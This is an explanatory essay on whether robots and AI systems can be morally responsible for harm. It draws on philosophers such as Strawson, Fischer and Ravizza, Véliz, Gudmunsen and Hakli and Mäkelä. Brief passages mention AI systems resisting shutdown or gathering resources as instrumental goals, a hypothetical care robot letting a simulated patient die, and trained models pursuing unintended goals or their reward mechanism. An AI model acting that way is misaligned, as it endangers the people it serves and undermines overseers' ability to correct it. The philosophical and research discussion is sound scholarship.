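# Whether a Robot's Moral Responsibility for Harm Can Be Inferred from Its Origin, Its Capacity or Its Future Potential

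## What it means to call a robot responsible, guilty or dangerous

Philosophers of technology and legal theorists debate whether a robot can be morally responsible for harm, in the sense of deserving blame for it, or whether only the people who design, sell and use it can. In this debate, "robot" means any artificial system that acts on the world, with or without a body, from a factory arm to an AI program that runs errands over the internet. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word more narrowly, for physical machines that sense their surroundings and exert force on them through parts such as grippers and wheels, and notes that very few of them look human.

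People often judge a robot before it has done anything. They call it a killer because of its makers' purpose, its abilities or its expected behaviour. Each judgement is an inference from a fact about the robot to a verdict. The verdict may be that the robot is dangerous, has a bad character or is guilty, and words such as "killer" and "responsible" blur the differences between them.

### Causing, deserving blame, owing, being bad and being dangerous

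"Responsible" has several meanings even when applied only to people. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a position, such as a sea captain's duty towards the ship. Where robots cause concern, these duties fall mainly on the people around them, including the developer who has to think through what a system might do. Judgements about the robot itself involve a slightly different set of five ideas.

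Causal responsibility for an event means having helped to cause it. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020) recalls a December 1981 newspaper report about an accident at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. A malfunctioning robot arm pushed a repairman against a gear-milling machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down before he went in. Both the arm and the missed shutdown were causes of his death. Dennett remarks that machines kill workers somewhere every day, and that this accident reached a Philadelphia newspaper because the public could imagine that a robot had a mind and evil intentions.

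Someone who is morally responsible for an outcome is a fit target of blame or praise for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether AI leaves some harms with nobody to blame, uses the example of a laboratory scientist to show how this differs from causing harm. She is handling a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but hardly anyone would condemn her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be to blame for the same deaths. Philosophers often explain such differences by two conditions, control and knowledge. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase. He is not to blame if a running child shoved him into it, because he lacked control, or if someone had just put it behind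 the door he was opening, because he didn't know it was there.

Legal liability is exposure to a penalty, or to a duty to pay, under the law. It usually follows fault, but not always. Under English law, a person can be guilty of being found drunk in a highway even if police officers carried him there, which *Legal and Moral Responsibility* criticises as unjust. Product liability law deliberately does not require fault. A new European Union directive, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises, extends this liability to software and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), a claimant has to show a defect, some damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, so the firm, rather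 than the robot, may owe compensation even if its engineers built the robot carefully.

Bad character is a settled disposition, such as cruelty or indifference to suffering, that reflects badly on whoever has it. A man who would happily watch a stranger drown has a bad character even if he never sees anyone drown.

A being's dangerousness is the probability and size of the harm it may cause, whether or not it would be to blame. A toddler holding a loaded pistol is very dangerous but not wicked. Conversely, a cruel man who can no longer move or speak may endanger nobody.

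### Why "murderer" says more than "killer"

"Killer" can mean anything that causes a death, including a disease or a bend in the road. "Murderer" has a narrower meaning. *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines murder as the unlawful killing of a human being, outside wartime, by a person of sound mind who intends to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. Killing in self-defence is not murder because it is lawful, and prosecutors do not have to prove a motive.

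Three requirements in that definition matter for robots. Someone must have died, the killer must have had a guilty mind (mens rea), and the killer must be the kind of being that can answer for what it did. For murder, mens rea means intent, though other crimes require less.

The last of these is easy to overlook because nearly every adult meets it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's remark that dogs and infants can kill but cannot murder. On Feinberg's account, the rules disqualify an infant from committing murder much as they disqualify a police chief from conducting a marriage. Gardner thinks this gets the explanation backwards. An infant cannot murder because it lacks the ability to explain its own conduct by reasons, either by justifying it or by offering an excuse. The explanation need not be good, since plenty of responsible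 people give terrible justifications. But a being that can give no explanation at all cannot take guidance from rules, and no rule can supply the missing ability.

Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* mentions, and a legislature could go further and declare robots answerable for crimes. On Feinberg's account, such a declaration might be enough to make them legally answerable. If Gardner is right, it would create a legal fiction, and whether a robot could really answer for a crime would still depend on the robot itself.

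*Legal and Moral Responsibility* illustrates answerability with a driver who has damaged a parked car. The owner does not, or should not, blame him yet, but does expect an explanation. The driver may justify what he did by saying that he swerved to miss a boy who ran into the road. He may instead offer an excuse, such as that the steering failed although he had maintained it properly. If he has no such explanation, or if he swerved to avoid a snail, the owner may fairly blame him. Answerability, the duty to give an account, comes before liability to blame and creates a presumption of it, which a good enough account can defeat. Calling a robot a murderer assumes that it could take part in this kind of exchange and would have no adequate justification or excuse. Which abilities it would need to take part is a large, separate question.

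### Judging a character and holding someone to account

Blame has two layers, attributability and accountability, which the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished in 1996 in reply to Susan Wolf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the exchange. Conduct is attributable to an agent when it comes from the agent's own values and so reveals something about them. Accountability concerns what others may demand of the agent and how they may treat it if it falls short. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* describes an accountable agent as one to whom sanctions can fairly apply.

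A man who grew up amid violence and neglect might despise strangers and rob one. The contempt is really his, and it is accurate to call him callous. But it may still be unfair to hold him to a standard that his upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for him to respect. Watson thought that accountability might have to be softened in such a case, while the judgement of character stands. Fairness matters to accountability because sanctions hurt, and an accurate description of someone's values is not yet a sanction.

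Calling a robot guilty is a stronger claim than saying it has a bad character. A robot can have a bad character only if it has values and its conduct expresses them. A rusted brake may kill people, but it has no values for its failure to express. For a robot to be guilty, it must also be fair to demand better of it and to punish it.

Philosophers disagree about how much the second layer adds. Wolf regarded attribution alone as shallow. She held that a person deserves blame only if she can form her values in the light of what is true and good, an ability that a traumatic childhood may damage. The philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as attributionists focus instead on whether an act, an omission or even a trait reflects the agent's own evaluative judgements. An attributionist who became convinced that a robot's conduct expressed its own judgements about what is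 worth caring for would already have most of the case for blaming it. Wolf would still want to know whether the robot could have come to care about the right things.

### Resenting a person and managing a hazard

Much of the modern discussion of blame goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962), a British Academy lecture that started from ordinary feelings between people. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment, like gratitude, is a response to the goodwill, ill will or indifference a person shows. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes and held that they rest on a demand that other people show us some regard.

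Two kinds of plea can calm resentment. "He didn't mean to" concerns the injury. We still expect regard from the agent, but accept that he did not withhold it on this occasion. "He's only a child" concerns the agent, and if we accept it, we stop demanding that regard from him. Watson later called the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption. A robot that harms someone could in principle be excused, if it can show ill will but showed none on this occasion, or exempted, if it is not the sort of being that can show ill will.

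People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt agent. They see a human being as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", or perhaps avoided. This attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, forgiveness or the sort of anger one adult has for another. People can fight with someone they see this way but cannot quarrel with him, and they can talk and even negotiate with him without reasoning with him. People now regularly talk and bargain with machines, but on this account the talking alone does not show that they treat the machine as a person.

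Strawson was writing about human beings, and about whether blame would survive the discovery that earlier causes determine everything we do. His contrast still applies to robots, but he noted that we can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, for reasons of policy or as a rest from the strain of involvement. An engineer who puts a fence around a robot is therefore treating it as a hazard without settling whether it could be to blame.

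Anger at a robot does not show that the robot is responsible, because an emotion can misrepresent its object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that fear fits its object if the object is dangerous, and that on several recent accounts resentment fits only if the thoughts it contains are true, for instance that the other person showed too little goodwill. Fear of a robot and resentment of it therefore need different evidence, even when the same news story provokes both.

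### Three robots that have harmed nobody

In each of the following cases, somebody might call the robot a killer, although nobody has died. This makes it hard to call the robot guilty, because according to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, moral responsibility for an outcome always requires some causal part in it. Anyone who blames these robots must therefore be blaming them for something other than a death.

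Take first a robot that engineers built as a weapon, to find people and kill them without a human decision, and that has sat in a warehouse ever since. The case concerns origin. Popular usage has already judged it, because "killer robots" is the common name for autonomous weapons as a class, and the name refers to what they are for. In 2025 *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* still described it as unclear how far fully autonomous weapons existed, though it cites a United Nations report on Libya about a drone, the Kargu-2, that may have attacked retreating soldiers without a data link to its operator. The inference runs:

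- Premise: the makers of this robot built it in order to kill people.
- Conclusion: this robot is a murderer at heart, and deserves blame as one.
- Missing premise: the makers' purpose has become the robot's own purpose, in a way that the robot can answer for.

The case for capacity is an industrial robot, strong enough to crush a skull, with no aims concerning people at all. It lifts and welds. Typical industrial robots, in the description that Müller gives, blindly follow a complete script, with little sensory input and no learning or reasoning. Here the step is from power to guilt:

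- Premise: this robot is able to kill a person.
- Conclusion: this robot is murderous, and deserves blame for it.
- Missing premise: what a being is able to do reveals what it is disposed to do, and that disposition expresses ill will or indifference for which the being can answer.

Nobody reasons this way about an anaesthetist, who could kill a patient on any working day. To call the industrial robot dangerous, we need to add much less, namely that people come within its reach and that something may go wrong when they do, as it did at Akashi.

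Future potential needs a hypothetical case. Suppose that a care robot watches over bedridden patients at night and can call a nurse. In simulated trials it usually does so. But when a call would break an instruction not to disturb the staff, it tends to stay silent while the simulated patient dies. It has not yet worked on a ward. A relative who reads the test results might well call it callous, or say that it is as good as guilty:

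- Premise: tests suggest that this robot would let a patient die in certain circumstances.
- Conclusion: this robot deserves blame now.
- Missing premise: the tests show how the robot would behave with real patients, its silence would express a disregard for them that it can answer for, and a being can deserve blame for what it would do before it has done it.

That last premise contains three claims that need different kinds of support. Engineers can investigate how well behaviour in trials predicts behaviour on a ward. Whether the silence would express disregard depends partly on how the robot works and partly on what disregard is. The claim about blame before the act is a moral claim, and would be just as contentious if the night nurse were human.

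## The capacities a robot needs before it can be blamed

A robot's "capacity for harm" can mean its power to cause harm or its capacity to answer for it. An industrial robot that lifts and welds has the first, as does a tiger. A robot would have the second if it could see why crushing a skull is wrong, hold back for that reason, and explain itself if it failed to. This second capacity does not depend on physical strength, since a frail old judge can still answer for what she does.

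A robot's power to cause harm is relevant only to how dangerous it is. Its capacity to answer for its actions shows that it can be blamed, but not that it deserves blame. Nearly every adult could answer for a murder, but hardly any deserve blame for one. So if engineers proved that a robot had all the relevant abilities of a normal adult, this would not count against it. It would mean only that, if the robot did something terrible, we could not dismiss blame on the grounds that it isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed.

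A moral agent is a being that can answer for its acts, but philosophers disagree about what this capacity consists of. Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* describes the usual view, on which a moral agent can freely choose its acts and knows right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong includes having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and recognizing which rules apply in a situation, for instance when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head. Most other conditions philosophers propose either spell out these two abilities or add to them.

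### Beliefs, aims and a choice between options

A being can be held responsible for harm only if it acted, rather than merely being part of an event. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets out three conditions for free choice. The being must be an intentional agent, pursuing goals on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning there is more than one thing it could do. It must also have causal control, meaning its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. For example, when someone raises an arm to vote in a committee, the intention makes the difference because the arm would have stayed down without it. Given the same intention, the arm would still have gone up if other details had varied a little.

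A sleepwalker who hurts someone does not meet these conditions, and neither does a person acting under a compulsion. The robot arm at Akashi does not meet them either, because it did not push the repairman to achieve any goal of its own.

A computer whose program and current state fix what it does next seems to have no alternative possibilities. List replies that we can describe the same system at several levels. A complete description of its circuits may leave only one next step. A description of its beliefs and goals omits most of that detail, so it fits many different circuit states, some of which lead to one action and some to another. At that level, the system has options. A critic may object that these options appear only because the description leaves things out. But the same would be true of a person whose brain followed deterministic laws, so the critic must either deny human choice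 as well or explain the difference.

List would test whether a robot meets the conditions by asking whether treating it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than any simpler description. A thermostat fails this test because a temperature and a switch explain everything it does. He thinks a simple chess program fails too. Dennett was more generous to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won the first game of its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He thought Deep Blue deserved more credit for that win than its engineers did, because it had found the winning moves itself. He did not think it could deserve blame, since it could not cheat and chess offers few other ways to do wrong.

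The evidence that current AI models have beliefs is stronger than the evidence that they have aims. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that language models may well have beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps them predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found internal representations of places and dates that stayed consistent when they varied the prompt. But a model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, which would be odd if it had settled beliefs. List does not try to decide whether any existing system meets all three conditions. He discusses a 2025 article in which Martela argues that agents built on language models already have free will in a functional sense.

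Even if Martela is right, such an agent might be no more responsible than a chimpanzee. List thinks it plausible that great apes have free will in his sense. But responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to think in moral terms, and he holds that animals largely lack it.

### Whether sampling is a kind of choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have even free will. These models produce text in small pieces, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. The software usually draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because a random draw involves no weighing of alternatives and no commitment to the result.

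List could accept this. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he still chooses it. Operators can set a model to always pick the most likely next piece of text, which removes the randomness, and this presumably wouldn't change either philosopher's mind. They disagree about what a system needs to have aims and commitments of its own.

Keshet holds that a being can be blamed only if its states mean something to it. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. A woman who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" can be mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and philosophers call the thermometer's kind derived and the woman's kind intrinsic. Only a being with the intrinsic kind, Keshet argues,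 can commit itself to a course of action and afterwards own or disown the act. Someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment, and we do not blame her. In his view, language models never make one either.

Functionalists reject the contrast. They hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal relations to inputs, other states and behaviour. On this view, a robot whose states had the right relations would have real beliefs and intentions. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a view of this kind by comparing robots with organised groups. People say that a company intends to close a factory, and they can mean it literally without supposing that the company has an inner life.

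Keshet replies that matching a person's input and output does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This does not fully answer the functionalist objection, because functionalists care about a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. He also needs to show why no internal organisation could be enough. One reason he offers is that text-only training connects words only to other words. That has less force against a robot that sees and handles the cups it talks about, although he points out that models with image or sound input often underuse it and rely on text instead.

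He also relies on the fact that training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text. This describes the first stage of training well, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. This does not prove that the model acquires goals of its own, but we cannot rule them out by saying that models only learn to predict text.

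Keshet bases his verdict on how the models work, so better behaviour alone would not change it. Better behaviour could change the verdict under List's approach if it became too complex to explain without attributing beliefs and goals.

### Thinking about one's own thoughts

Dennett thought that Deep Blue lacked higher-order intentionality and that every culpable agent needs it. Higher-order intentionality means having beliefs about one's own beliefs, desires about one's own desires, and so on. An agent with this ability can notice a bad habit in its own thinking and correct it, so people can criticise and teach it. It can also lie. Dennett's example is HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL declares that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett remarks that a being capable of meaning this must also be capable of not meaning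 it.

This condition would excuse infants and probably most animals. A toddler who grabs a toy wants the toy but has no opinion about whether that desire is worth acting on. The condition would not excuse a psychopath who plans a fraud, hides his intentions and reflects on what he wants out of life.

Some self-monitoring is not enough to show that a machine has the ability. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had fixed that policy, and it could not examine or revise the policy or discuss the themes in its own play. Language models can discuss their earlier answers, find faults in them and try another approach, so they now do much of what Dennett found missing. Keshet still sees no endorsement in this. On his account, a model that generates several lines of reasoning and keeps the most frequent or most consistent one is only doing more statistical selection.

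He adds that a model may argue in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another that they may break them, and that it has no capacity to reconcile the two. This seems too strong as stated, since a current model that is shown both passages can often point out the conflict and say which claim it would give up. A more lasting difficulty is that the model may not carry this decision into the next conversation unless its developers have given it some form of memory. A person who settled the conflict anew every morning, sometimes one way and sometimes the other, would not be very committed to keeping promises.

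### Responding to reasons

Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to adjust one's conduct to them. The best-known test for it comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They consider what the process that actually led to an act would have produced if the agent had had good reason to do something else. A responsible agent would recognise such reasons in a range of cases, in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of the reasons must be moral. The agent need not always act on them, and it is enough that the same process could lead it to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case. A stricter rule would excuse weak-willed people, who know what they ought to do and don't do it.

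This is a compatibilist test, because we can sensibly ask what the process would do with different inputs even if earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Testers can apply this test to the care robot that was told not to disturb the staff by changing one fact at a time. If the robot calls the nurse once they withdraw the instruction, but never because of anything about the patient, it responds to instructions and not to need. If it calls only when the patient's name is in capital letters, nobody could recognise the pattern as a response to reasons. If it weighs the danger to the patient against the staff's need for rest, and changes its decision as the danger grows, that would be evidence of reasons-responsiveness, at least in trials. Testers can also restart the same software from the same state thousands of times, which nobody can do with a human suspect.

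Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides the ability to respond to moral reasons into three parts, using the example of Aleks, who is choosing a way home. The quick path would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice that someone would get hurt, count this against taking the quick path, and change his route. A robot could fail at any of these steps. A car might detect a pedestrian perfectly but give the pedestrian's safety no weight when choosing its speed. Another robot might give full weight to people's pain but be unable to recognize it in their faces.

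People are excused from blame if they cannot control their conduct or cannot understand its moral character. Himma's examples are a man injected by someone else with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, and people with some psychotic conditions. Dennett adds victims of brainwashing, who can no longer be "moved by reasons" because new evidence and argument hardly affect them. Small children respond to some reasons but not others.

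Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argued that algorithms fail this condition completely because people can programme them but cannot persuade them with good reasons. No argument, for example, could turn a killer robot into a pacifist. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, and her tired arms are not a reason for it to help.

The outward part of this claim is out of date, because anyone can now give a language model an argument and watch its answer change. Keshet grants that models produce sophisticated moral arguments and judgements that suit the context. He denies that they recognise reasons as reasons, and attributes the changes to statistical correlations. But Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the pattern of responses a process would give, and a statistical process could in principle produce the right pattern. The regularity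 of the pattern therefore matters a great deal, and current models have a mixed record on this. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, whose 2025 study Keshet cites, found that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. People have such biases too and we still blame them, so the finding suggests that the models respond to moral reasons unreliably rather than not at all.

### A machine that copies moral decisions

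Gudmunsen uses a thought experiment, the Moral Decision Machine, to argue that a machine could respond adequately to moral reasons and still not be responsible. In the distant future, computer scientists build a vast database of moral decisions people made over hundreds of years and the facts surrounding each one. The machine surveys its situation, searches the database for a past situation that matches in every relevant respect, and does exactly what the person did.

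The Moral Decision Machine is a reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued in 2015 that if nobody can reduce morality to rules that a morally uneducated person could apply, then machines cannot respond properly to moral reasons. The machine uses no moral rules. Suppose it has to negotiate with a hostage-taker. The hostages' welfare, the risk to the police and the chance of a peaceful surrender all matter, and each depends on ordinary facts about the scene. The machine finds a case in which a human negotiator faced matching facts and copies that person's response. Gudmunsen argues that the machine therefore responds to the same moral reasons as the human did.

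One objection he considers is that the machine may be erratic. It might talk patiently over a megaphone one hour because it is copying a cautious negotiator, then prepare to storm the building the next because its new match is a reckless one. He answers that most negotiators respond in roughly similar ways, so the machine would seem odd but not incompetent. This may not settle the objection, since changing tactics halfway through a siege can be worse than following either plan throughout. The machine could treat the negotiation so far as one of the relevant facts, but close matches would then be much rarer.

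Another objection is that the machine's judgement comes from other people. Gudmunsen replies that someone who uses a calculator still acts for her own reasons, and that the machine's database is as much a part of it as a brain is of a person.

He nevertheless denies that the machine is responsible, because it depends entirely on moral deference, which means accepting a moral belief on someone else's word alone. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong, and accepts this without further thought. Many philosophers find something wrong with this, though taking her friend's word about a train time would be fine. One explanation is that Eleanor does not understand why eating meat is wrong, so she might not see that it applies to chicken. Another is that she cannot easily tell who is a moral expert. A third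 is that the belief does not express her own character and values, so she is not fully autonomous in acting on it.

Gudmunsen thinks that only the autonomy explanation of what is wrong with deference counts against the machine. The machine has no moral judgement except what it copies, so it has good reason to rely on people, just as a blind person has good reason to rely on directions. But its actions do not come from its own values. If deference undermines autonomy, and responsibility requires autonomy, then the machine is not responsible for what it does.

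He may be too quick to credit the machine with moral understanding. He infers this understanding from its adequate responses to moral reasons, although he earlier allowed that it might not be able to express, identify or understand them. On Hills's account, which Semler sets out, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar but different case. The machine can only replay a human explanation, not construct one. Its lack of understanding might then be enough to excuse it, whatever we think about its autonomy.

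Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems also defer, including those that learn from human feedback, and treats language models as a possible borderline case. The comparison is loose because a language model normally computes an answer from weights adjusted in training, often for a case that nobody has described before, rather than looking up a stored decision and repeating it. It can also give reasons and extend them to a new case, which Eleanor could not do. Children also take their first moral beliefs from other people, and hardly anyone objects, because children can later examine those beliefs for themselves. So the origin of a model's moral views in human text does not show that it still defers, unless being designed is itself a way of lacking autonomy, a possibility Gudmunsen goes on to consider.

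### Feeling, and the case of the psychopath

Himma holds that free choice and moral knowledge both require consciousness. He thinks praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Véliz asks for sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She argues that an agent that has never felt pain cannot understand what it does to someone when it hurts them. Its "values" would be items on a list with numbers attached, and nothing would move it to act on them.

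Semler replies that we can grasp a wrong without having felt anything like it. People understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what octopus pain is like. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters morally that another person is one. Véliz can accept these examples, because she requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, not every kind. But then she must explain how a minor pain, such as a stubbed toe, helps someone understand exile. Semler also imagines a being that feels nothing but has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to excuse such a being but admits that none exists, so the argument is partly speculative.

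Psychopaths are the nearest human comparison. They can be highly intelligent and can report accurately what other people consider wrong, but they show little remorse or sympathy. Véliz agrees with philosophers who think they are not full moral agents, because they do not appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons. On her account, sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, since psychopaths can feel pain. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead understand morality and not care, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents. Or they may be exempt because they govern themselves poorly in general, not because they lack sympathy. Dennett points out that the law does not excuse a murderer for being cold-blooded, since mens rea requires purposes and beliefs but no emotion.

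If psychopaths deserve blame, then lacking remorse or sympathy is not enough to excuse a robot. If they do not, a robot that recites moral rules but is never moved by them has a similar excuse. But a psychopath is conscious, and usually wants money, freedom or admiration for himself. A robot might have neither consciousness nor such desires, so even someone who blames psychopaths could consistently exempt the robot.

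There is no agreed way to tell whether a robot feels anything. Novelli, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Ethics*, argues that a robot's behaviour can be evidence of feeling, and applies the argument to the deficits of psychopaths. Such evidence is hard to interpret in language models, because they have learned from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings and can produce similar writing whether or not they feel anything. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who say that algorithms are sentient. In 2026, Keshet still found no evidence that language models have a first-person perspective.

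### Being open to punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer for an atrocity by an autonomous weapon. He rules out the weapon because, he argues, nobody can punish it. On his account, holding someone responsible means regarding them as a fit subject of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer is not one. If a weapon could suffer, its interests would matter, and armies would have less reason to send it to war in place of soldiers. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the worry that nobody would be left to punish the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

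The condition is meant to give blame a purpose by ensuring that victims can demand a sacrifice from the wrongdoer. Véliz similarly argues that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", since losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom.

But the condition gives strange results as a test of human guilt. A poisoner who falls into a permanent coma an hour after the murder can no longer be punished, but she is still guilty. Sparrow's defenders could say that she only needs to have been able to suffer punishment when she acted. But they would still have to excuse a killer who had stopped caring about everything, including his own liberty and life, and few people would consider him innocent for that reason.

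The ability to suffer seems more relevant to how an agent can be held accountable than to whether it did wrong. Semler similarly concedes that if the purpose of praise is to make an agent happy, there is no point in praising a robot that feels nothing, though the robot might still be praiseworthy.

A robot's response to correction would not show that it deserved punishment. Engineers also correct brakes and thermostats, and doing so belongs to what Strawson called the objective attitude. This weakens one reply to Sparrow, which is that punishment has other purposes, such as correcting the offender, and that we could correct a robot by retraining it.

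Véliz warns that signs of self-protection are weak evidence that a robot has anything to lose. A system may resist being switched off, or gather resources, only because this helps it finish its task, and she does not count such instrumental goals as caring about anything.

### Children and partial responsibility

Children fall somewhere between the two cases considered so far, being a moral agent and not being one. In *Sinful AI*, Wilby (2023) takes up the philosopher David Shoemaker's proposal that responsibility includes answerability as well as attributability and accountability. In Shoemaker's sense, an agent is answerable for an act if the act could have come from a choice made in light of the alternatives. A girl may hit her brother out of real jealousy and after some thought, but we may still not hold her fully accountable, because she cannot yet give other people the regard we expect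 of adults.

Wilby suggests that an AI that is sensitive to harm and can deliberate about means, but has no ends of its own, might be answerable and accountable for conduct that is not attributable to it. The accountability is hard to accept, because if the robot's conduct reflects nothing it cares about, it is unclear what disregard anyone could resent. Answerability without attributability is easier to imagine, and current language models come close to it. They can compare alternatives and explain at length why it is wrong to hit one's brother. A five-year-old does this badly, but she cares about her brother, and nobody has shown that a model cares about anyone. Philosophers will therefore rate the model above the child if they base blame on reasoning, but below her if they base it on caring.

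## Whether being designed excuses or condemns a robot

Some people argue that a robot cannot be to blame because it only does what its makers built it to do. Others argue that an autonomous weapon is a killer, whatever it has done so far, because its makers built it to kill. The first argument would matter most if engineers one day built a robot with every ability that blame requires, because its origin might then be its only defence.

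### The argument that engineered values are not the robot's own

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) argues that even a robot with sophisticated mental abilities might not be responsible, because of how it came to have them. The paper supposes that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions, and the ability to examine its own values and keep the ones it finds best supported. It grants the robot all of this because many arguments against robot responsibility rely on robots lacking some ability, such as feeling or self-reflection, and roboticists can always reply that they will build that ability into the next generation.

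They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's historical view, on which an agent's responsibility depends partly on how it acquired its values. In Mele's example, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth cares more about many other things, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to instil the same values in Beth and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves long days in the office and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. The two women have become psychologically alike in every relevant respect, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

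Mele explains the difference partly by asking whether an agent can shed a value. She cannot shed it if her psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she did not arrange this herself, Mele calls the value compelled and denies that she possesses it authentically. He adds that a compelled value need not replace an earlier one. If a devil created an agent with unsheddable values, those values would be compelled from the start.

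Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots in roughly the following steps:

1. A robot is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a compelled value, meaning one that it cannot shed and did not itself make unsheddable.
3. Other people have to give a robot some objective, because without one it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn.
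4. In a robot that learns by reinforcement, this objective is the reward function, the rule that scores its results, and the robot cannot shed it.
5. The objective is therefore a compelled value.
6. So the robot's history undermines its responsibility for whatever it does because of that objective, even if it learned the details for itself and surprised its designers.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast such a robot with the son of a tyrannical soldier, who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, the son begins to doubt what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone can even imagine this story with a robot as the main character.

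In 2016 they used the argument mainly to explain why people feel that robots are not moral agents. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argued more firmly that no product of engineering can have the autonomy that responsibility requires. They added that robots, if they cannot be moral agents, cannot bear even part of the responsibility for what people and machines do together.

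### Whether a reward function is a value

The fourth step is wrong about how reinforcement learning works. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the system does not have to represent the score or want it. Developers can usually stop the scoring once training ends, and the finished system behaves as before. A reward function is therefore more like a teacher's marking scheme than a pupil's ambition. A pupil who gets high marks for neat work may come to care about neatness, marks or pleasing the teacher, or may just form a habit.

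Experiments confirm that a trained system may pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says this happens when a system earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there is more probable, on average, if we model it as an agent pursuing some goal than if we model it as a device without one. The second condition excludes systems that have stopped working. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in buildings where the post room is always beside the lift. In a building with a different layout, it might travel quickly and safely to the lift and wait there with the post instead of taking it to the post room.

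*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a model can learn an unintended goal even if every reward in training was correct, because the intended goal is often correlated with other things. It also mentions a scenario in which a system trained on human feedback comes to pursue the mechanism that delivers its rewards. So a model might end up pursuing reward, but researchers would have to establish this for each model.

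How developers train a system also affects the risk that it learns the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training a system to maximise its average score across many environments with training it to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the system's score and the best possible score. The paper proves that a system can learn the wrong goal when training comes close to the first objective, but not when it comes close to the second. In simple computer-generated grid worlds, a standard method based on averages did produce wrong goals. Methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution. Grid worlds are far simpler than anything a language model deals with, so these results do not show how often language models learn the wrong goal.

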